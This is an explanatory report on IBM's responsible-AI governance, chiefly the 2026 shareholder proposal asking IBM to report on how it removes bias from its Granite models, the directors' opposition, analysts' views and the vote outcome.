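The second case study is about IBM's employees. In 2025 IBM joined a group of companies whose senior human resources and technology leaders met monthly to discuss responsible AI. It also interviewed selected employees about how they would like to use AI in their jobs. The non-profit Partnership on AI, which helped lead the group and had worked with IBM before, then spoke to senior IBM leaders and published the case study as *How IBM’s Responsible Technology Team Created Multiple Avenues for Employee Feedback*.

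IBM's annual reports describe AI ethics mainly as something senior staff oversee, so it is useful to know that IBM also asked employees whose work AI will change for their views. But those views reach the public through the employees' managers. Partnership on AI's summary focuses on lessons for other companies, such as that acting on feedback builds trust. It does not give the number of employees IBM interviewed or identify a use of AI that IBM dropped or changed because of their feedback.

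## The 2026 shareholder request for a report on AI bias

The National Center for Public Policy Research, a conservative think tank in Washington that owned at least seven IBM shares, submitted a proposal for a vote at IBM's annual meeting on 28 April 2026. It asked the directors to report within a year on the methods IBM uses to remove bias from its AI models. IBM's *Proxy Statement* (2026), sent to shareholders before the meeting, contains the proposal and the directors' case against it, which defends IBM's AI disclosures.

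### What the National Center asked for

Besides a list of methods, the National Center asked IBM for an assessment of the risk that avoiding "disparate impact" would make its models' outputs less accurate and less trusted. In US discrimination law, disparate impact occurs when a rule or tool treats everyone the same on paper but produces unequal results between groups, as when far fewer women than men pass a test.

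The National Center argued that data often reflects actual differences in outcomes, and that adjusting a model to remove them may make its results "less representative of reality". Whether the adjustment makes the model less accurate depends on why the gap exists. Suppose a tool recommends 60% of the men who apply for a job and 40% of the women. If the men in that pool have more relevant experience, equalizing the rates means passing over some better-qualified people. But if the tool learned from managers who underrated women, equalizing the rates could bring in better candidates, even though the results would match the managers' old decisions less closely.

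The National Center suggested that the report explain how IBM tells these situations apart, what safeguards it has against distorting data, whether it balances fairness measures against accuracy, and what business risk it faces if customers think it has overcorrected. Someone more worried about discrimination than overcorrection could reasonably want the same information.

In support of the proposal, the National Center cited a Stanford study in which people from both main US parties perceived a left-leaning slant in four widely used models. It also cited a July 2025 White House order against "woke" AI, which commits the federal government not to buy models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas". The order could affect IBM's business because the company sells to governments. But the National Center cited no test of IBM's own models. Political slant is also a different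 problem from disparate impact, since a model can give politically neutral answers and still rank women below equally qualified men.

Conservative groups had put pressure on IBM before. The Heritage Foundation says it agreed in 2025 to withdraw a proposal about hiring after IBM changed its corporate policies. In 2026, Heritage had another proposal, about IBM's charitable support, on the same ballot as the National Center's.

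The National Center titled its proposal "AI Bias Audit", but it requested a report by the directors and didn't require an outside check. According to MarketBeat's automated summary, *IBM Stockholders Back All Management Proposals, Reject Shareholder Measures at 2026 AGM* (2026), Steve Milloy presented the proposal at the meeting and warned about "garbage in, garbage out".

### The directors' case

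The directors gave five main reasons to vote against the proposal:

- IBM already publishes the information.
- Its models are open source, which makes them as transparent as possible.
- Its record score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) shows that it leads the industry in openness.
- Clients can correct bias in the applications they build on IBM's models.
- Another report would waste the company's resources.

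They also accepted part of the National Center's argument, writing that work on fairness "must not compromise the model's overall reliability and accuracy". This statement of principle is the closest they came to discussing the trade-off, but the National Center had asked how IBM puts such a principle into practice.

As evidence, the directors cited IBM's technical reports, its model cards (short documents that describe a model) and its answers to the Foundation Model Transparency Index, but not the Impact Report or any earlier ESG report. This choice makes sense because the ESG reports' pages on technology ethics contain little about how IBM tests Granite. The directors mentioned "responsible technology review boards" as a useful safeguard in general, but did not describe anything IBM's own review board had done about bias.

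### How much is already public

The directors' claim is best supported on methods. In the answers that Stanford CRFM published, IBM lists discrimination as one of seven risks it considers when developing Granite. It says it addresses all seven through supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of good answers. IBM Research says its researchers also filtered the training data for bias. They generate practice questions and answers for each of about 80 internal policies on how the model should handle sensitive topics.

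A shareholder could piece together an outline of IBM's methods from this. The 80 policies probably contain much of what the National Center wanted, such as when the model should decline to answer a provocative question, but the IBM Research article describes them without quoting any.

IBM also reports that Granite 3.0 8B Instruct scored 0.85 for discrimination on AttaQ, a set of questions written to provoke harmful answers, where a higher score is better. This is useful evidence of how the model responds to provocation but poor evidence about disparate impact, because a model could refuse every offensive request and still recommend men and women for jobs at different rates.

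IBM told Stanford that it would hold back any model that averaged less than 0.8 across the seven risks. This is a definite threshold, which the Pillars of Trust lack, but a model can meet it despite a bad score on one risk. Granite would still have passed with a discrimination score as low as 0.51, given its scores on the other six risks.

The public documents are weakest on accuracy, the part of the request that mattered most to the National Center. To find out how a bias correction affects accuracy, IBM would need to test a model with and without it. IBM told Stanford that it does not measure risk before fine-tuning, because at that stage the model has not learned to follow instructions and the usual tests don't suit it. This is a fair technical reason, but IBM could still fine-tune two versions, one with the safety examples and one without, and compare their bias and accuracy. It publishes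 Granite's scores in mathematics, coding and reasoning only for the finished model, so a reader can't tell whether the safety training raised or lowered them.

IBM's description of how Granite should behave leaves a similar gap. IBM told Stanford that it configures the model to be "factually correct, neutral, and considerate" and to "encourage inclusivity". These aims are usually compatible, but the National Center was asking about cases where they conflict, and IBM did not tell Stanford which takes priority.

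Under one heading, the directors wrote that the information "is already publicly available", but by the end of the statement they described it as "largely" available. They seem to have noticed that their earlier claim was too broad.

### What openness and a high score can show

Because Granite's weights are public, a researcher could give the model pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name and publish the results without asking IBM. This makes unequal results much easier to look for than in a closed model. Studying the trade-off would be harder, because the researcher would need an otherwise identical model without IBM's bias correction. The weights would not show how IBM's directors judge the risk to the business, which the National Center had also suggested they discuss.

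The directors reported the FMTI result correctly and noted that IBM's gain was the largest of any developer that year. They added that half as many companies had submitted their own reports in 2025 as in 2024. These facts compare IBM with other developers, but the National Center had asked about IBM's own methods.

The index also measures disclosure rather than good practice. One of IBM's 95 points is for disclosing how well its safety measures work, and the scorers awarded it because IBM explained why it had not measured risk before applying them, and so had made no before-and-after comparison. The directors used the score that includes this point to support their claim that the information was public.

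### Leaving bias to the clients

The directors wrote that IBM's models are smaller than others, aimed at businesses, and not "general purpose, consumer-facing models". Clients adapt the models to particular tasks, and IBM gives them tools for reducing bias as they do so. The directors named three methods that IBM had developed (FairIJ, Equi-tuning and FairReprogram) but gave no results for any of them. Researchers who publish such methods usually report accuracy alongside fairness, so IBM may well have relevant figures, which would have been a better answer to the National Center than the FMTI score.

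There is a good argument for giving clients much of this work. An employer knows what a job requires and which laws apply, and unequal results may appear only once it uses the tool on its own applicants. But IBM has already adjusted the model, and the employer can't easily judge how much more correction to apply without knowing what those adjustments did.

IBM also builds applications itself. It told Stanford that seven of its products use Granite, including watsonx Orchestrate. According to MarketBeat, IBM offers ready-made AI agents for human resources in Orchestrate. IBM listed a client's job-matching engine among Granite's benefits, saying it cut data processing and analysis time by 65%, but gave no figure for how the engine's matches differed between groups. IBM also said it has no data on how outside customers use Granite, so it probably couldn't report how often they find bias or whether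 they manage to correct it.

Four days before the vote, the trade publication CIO asked analysts and consultants about the dispute, and most considered IBM's position broadly correct (*IBM shareholder proposal demands IBM defend AI bias protocols*, 2026). Mike Leone of Moor Insights & Strategy said that IBM discloses more about bias than most vendors and that a new report "would mostly repeat what's already out there". Noah Kenney of the consultancy Digital 520 agreed that IBM had its facts right. He thought the National Center was "asking the right question for the wrong reason", because most bias comes from the training data and companies mainly measure it in the outputs. His criticism applies more to IBM's published tests than to its methods, since IBM filters its training data.

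Others had reservations about the role IBM gave its clients. Chris Hood, an independent strategist, called IBM's position "technically defensible and practically insufficient". Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research praised IBM for putting its principles into practice more deliberately than most companies, but saw its reliance on clients as a quiet admission that work on the model is only a first step. Manish Jain of Info-Tech Research Group said that the industry was doing everything it could to shift responsibility for removing bias to customers, and that "accountability is the victim". He called for independent audits, standard benchmarks and clearer disclosure.

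Several of the analysts also doubted that anyone could "eliminate" bias, as the National Center's request had put it. Carmi Levy, an independent analyst, pointed out that people disagree about what an unbiased result would be. Nader Henein of Gartner said this is why most AI regulation concentrates on systems that affect people's lives or livelihoods, and requires human oversight of them. These are good reasons to ask IBM to report on how it reduces bias rather than how it eliminates it. They don't make the report redundant, and none of the analysts CIO quoted cited a published figure for how much IBM's corrections reduce accuracy.

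### The cost of another report

The directors said that preparing the report would divert management's attention, but they did not estimate the cost. This argument is hard to reconcile with their claim that the information is already public, because collecting existing information should take little work. If the report would take up much of management's time, IBM probably has not done some of the analysis.

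The directors could have raised a stronger objection. Unlike the Heritage Foundation's proposal, the National Center's did not limit the report to a reasonable cost or allow IBM to leave out confidential information. The directors could also have addressed the central question in a paragraph of the proxy statement by saying whether IBM had measured how its bias corrections affected accuracy and, if so, what it found.

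### The vote

Shareholders rejected the proposal by 565,479,507 votes to 14,185,799, according to IBM's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). The proposal received 2.4% of the vote, and holders of another 10.9 million shares abstained.

The vote total does not show how many of the other 97.6% were satisfied with IBM's AI disclosures, because shareholders could vote only on the request as the National Center had written it. An investor who wanted to know how many biased systems IBM's reviewers had caught would have had little reason to support a report focused on overcorrection. Others may have thought the disclosures were sufficient, followed the directors' advice or disliked the sponsor's politics.

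The Heritage Foundation's proposal on charitable support, which was unrelated to AI, received 2.2% at the same meeting. As You Sow's *Shareholders Reject Anti-DEI Resolutions by 99%, Again* (2026), from a group that campaigns against such proposals, put average support at about 1% for 22 resolutions opposing corporate diversity programs that year. The AI bias result therefore looks fairly normal for a conservative proposal on a social issue. IBM's shareholders were willing to vote against the directors' position on other subjects, and 37.3% supported a right to act by written consent, without a meeting.

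Some investors probably accepted IBM's argument that the report would be redundant. The investment firm Anima gave that reason for opposing the Heritage Foundation's proposal, in a database run by PRI, a responsible investment network. But investors can also ask about AI without voting for a proposal. In the proxy statement, IBM says that after its 2025 meeting it contacted the owners of more than 76% of the shares voted there. It lists "responsible and ethical AI", especially its effect on jobs and retraining, among the topics shareholders wanted to hear more about that year. Interest in the subject went beyond the 2.4%, although IBM does not say whether its answers satisfied shareholders.

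The 2026 results are also an unreliable guide to trends. Companies that want to leave a proposal off the ballot normally ask staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, whether they would object. The staff largely withdrew from that process in 2026, and *The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, warns against reading too much into the season's results.

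Earlier proposals that contrasted the ethics claims in IBM's 2021 and 2022 ESG reports with its business in China won more support than the 2026 request. They received 7.10% and 5.64%, according to PRI's *Public report on congruency in China business operations and ESG activities* and *Report on Congruency in China Business Operations and ESG Activities*. In 2026, neither the National Center nor the directors cited IBM's annual ESG reporting in their arguments about AI bias.
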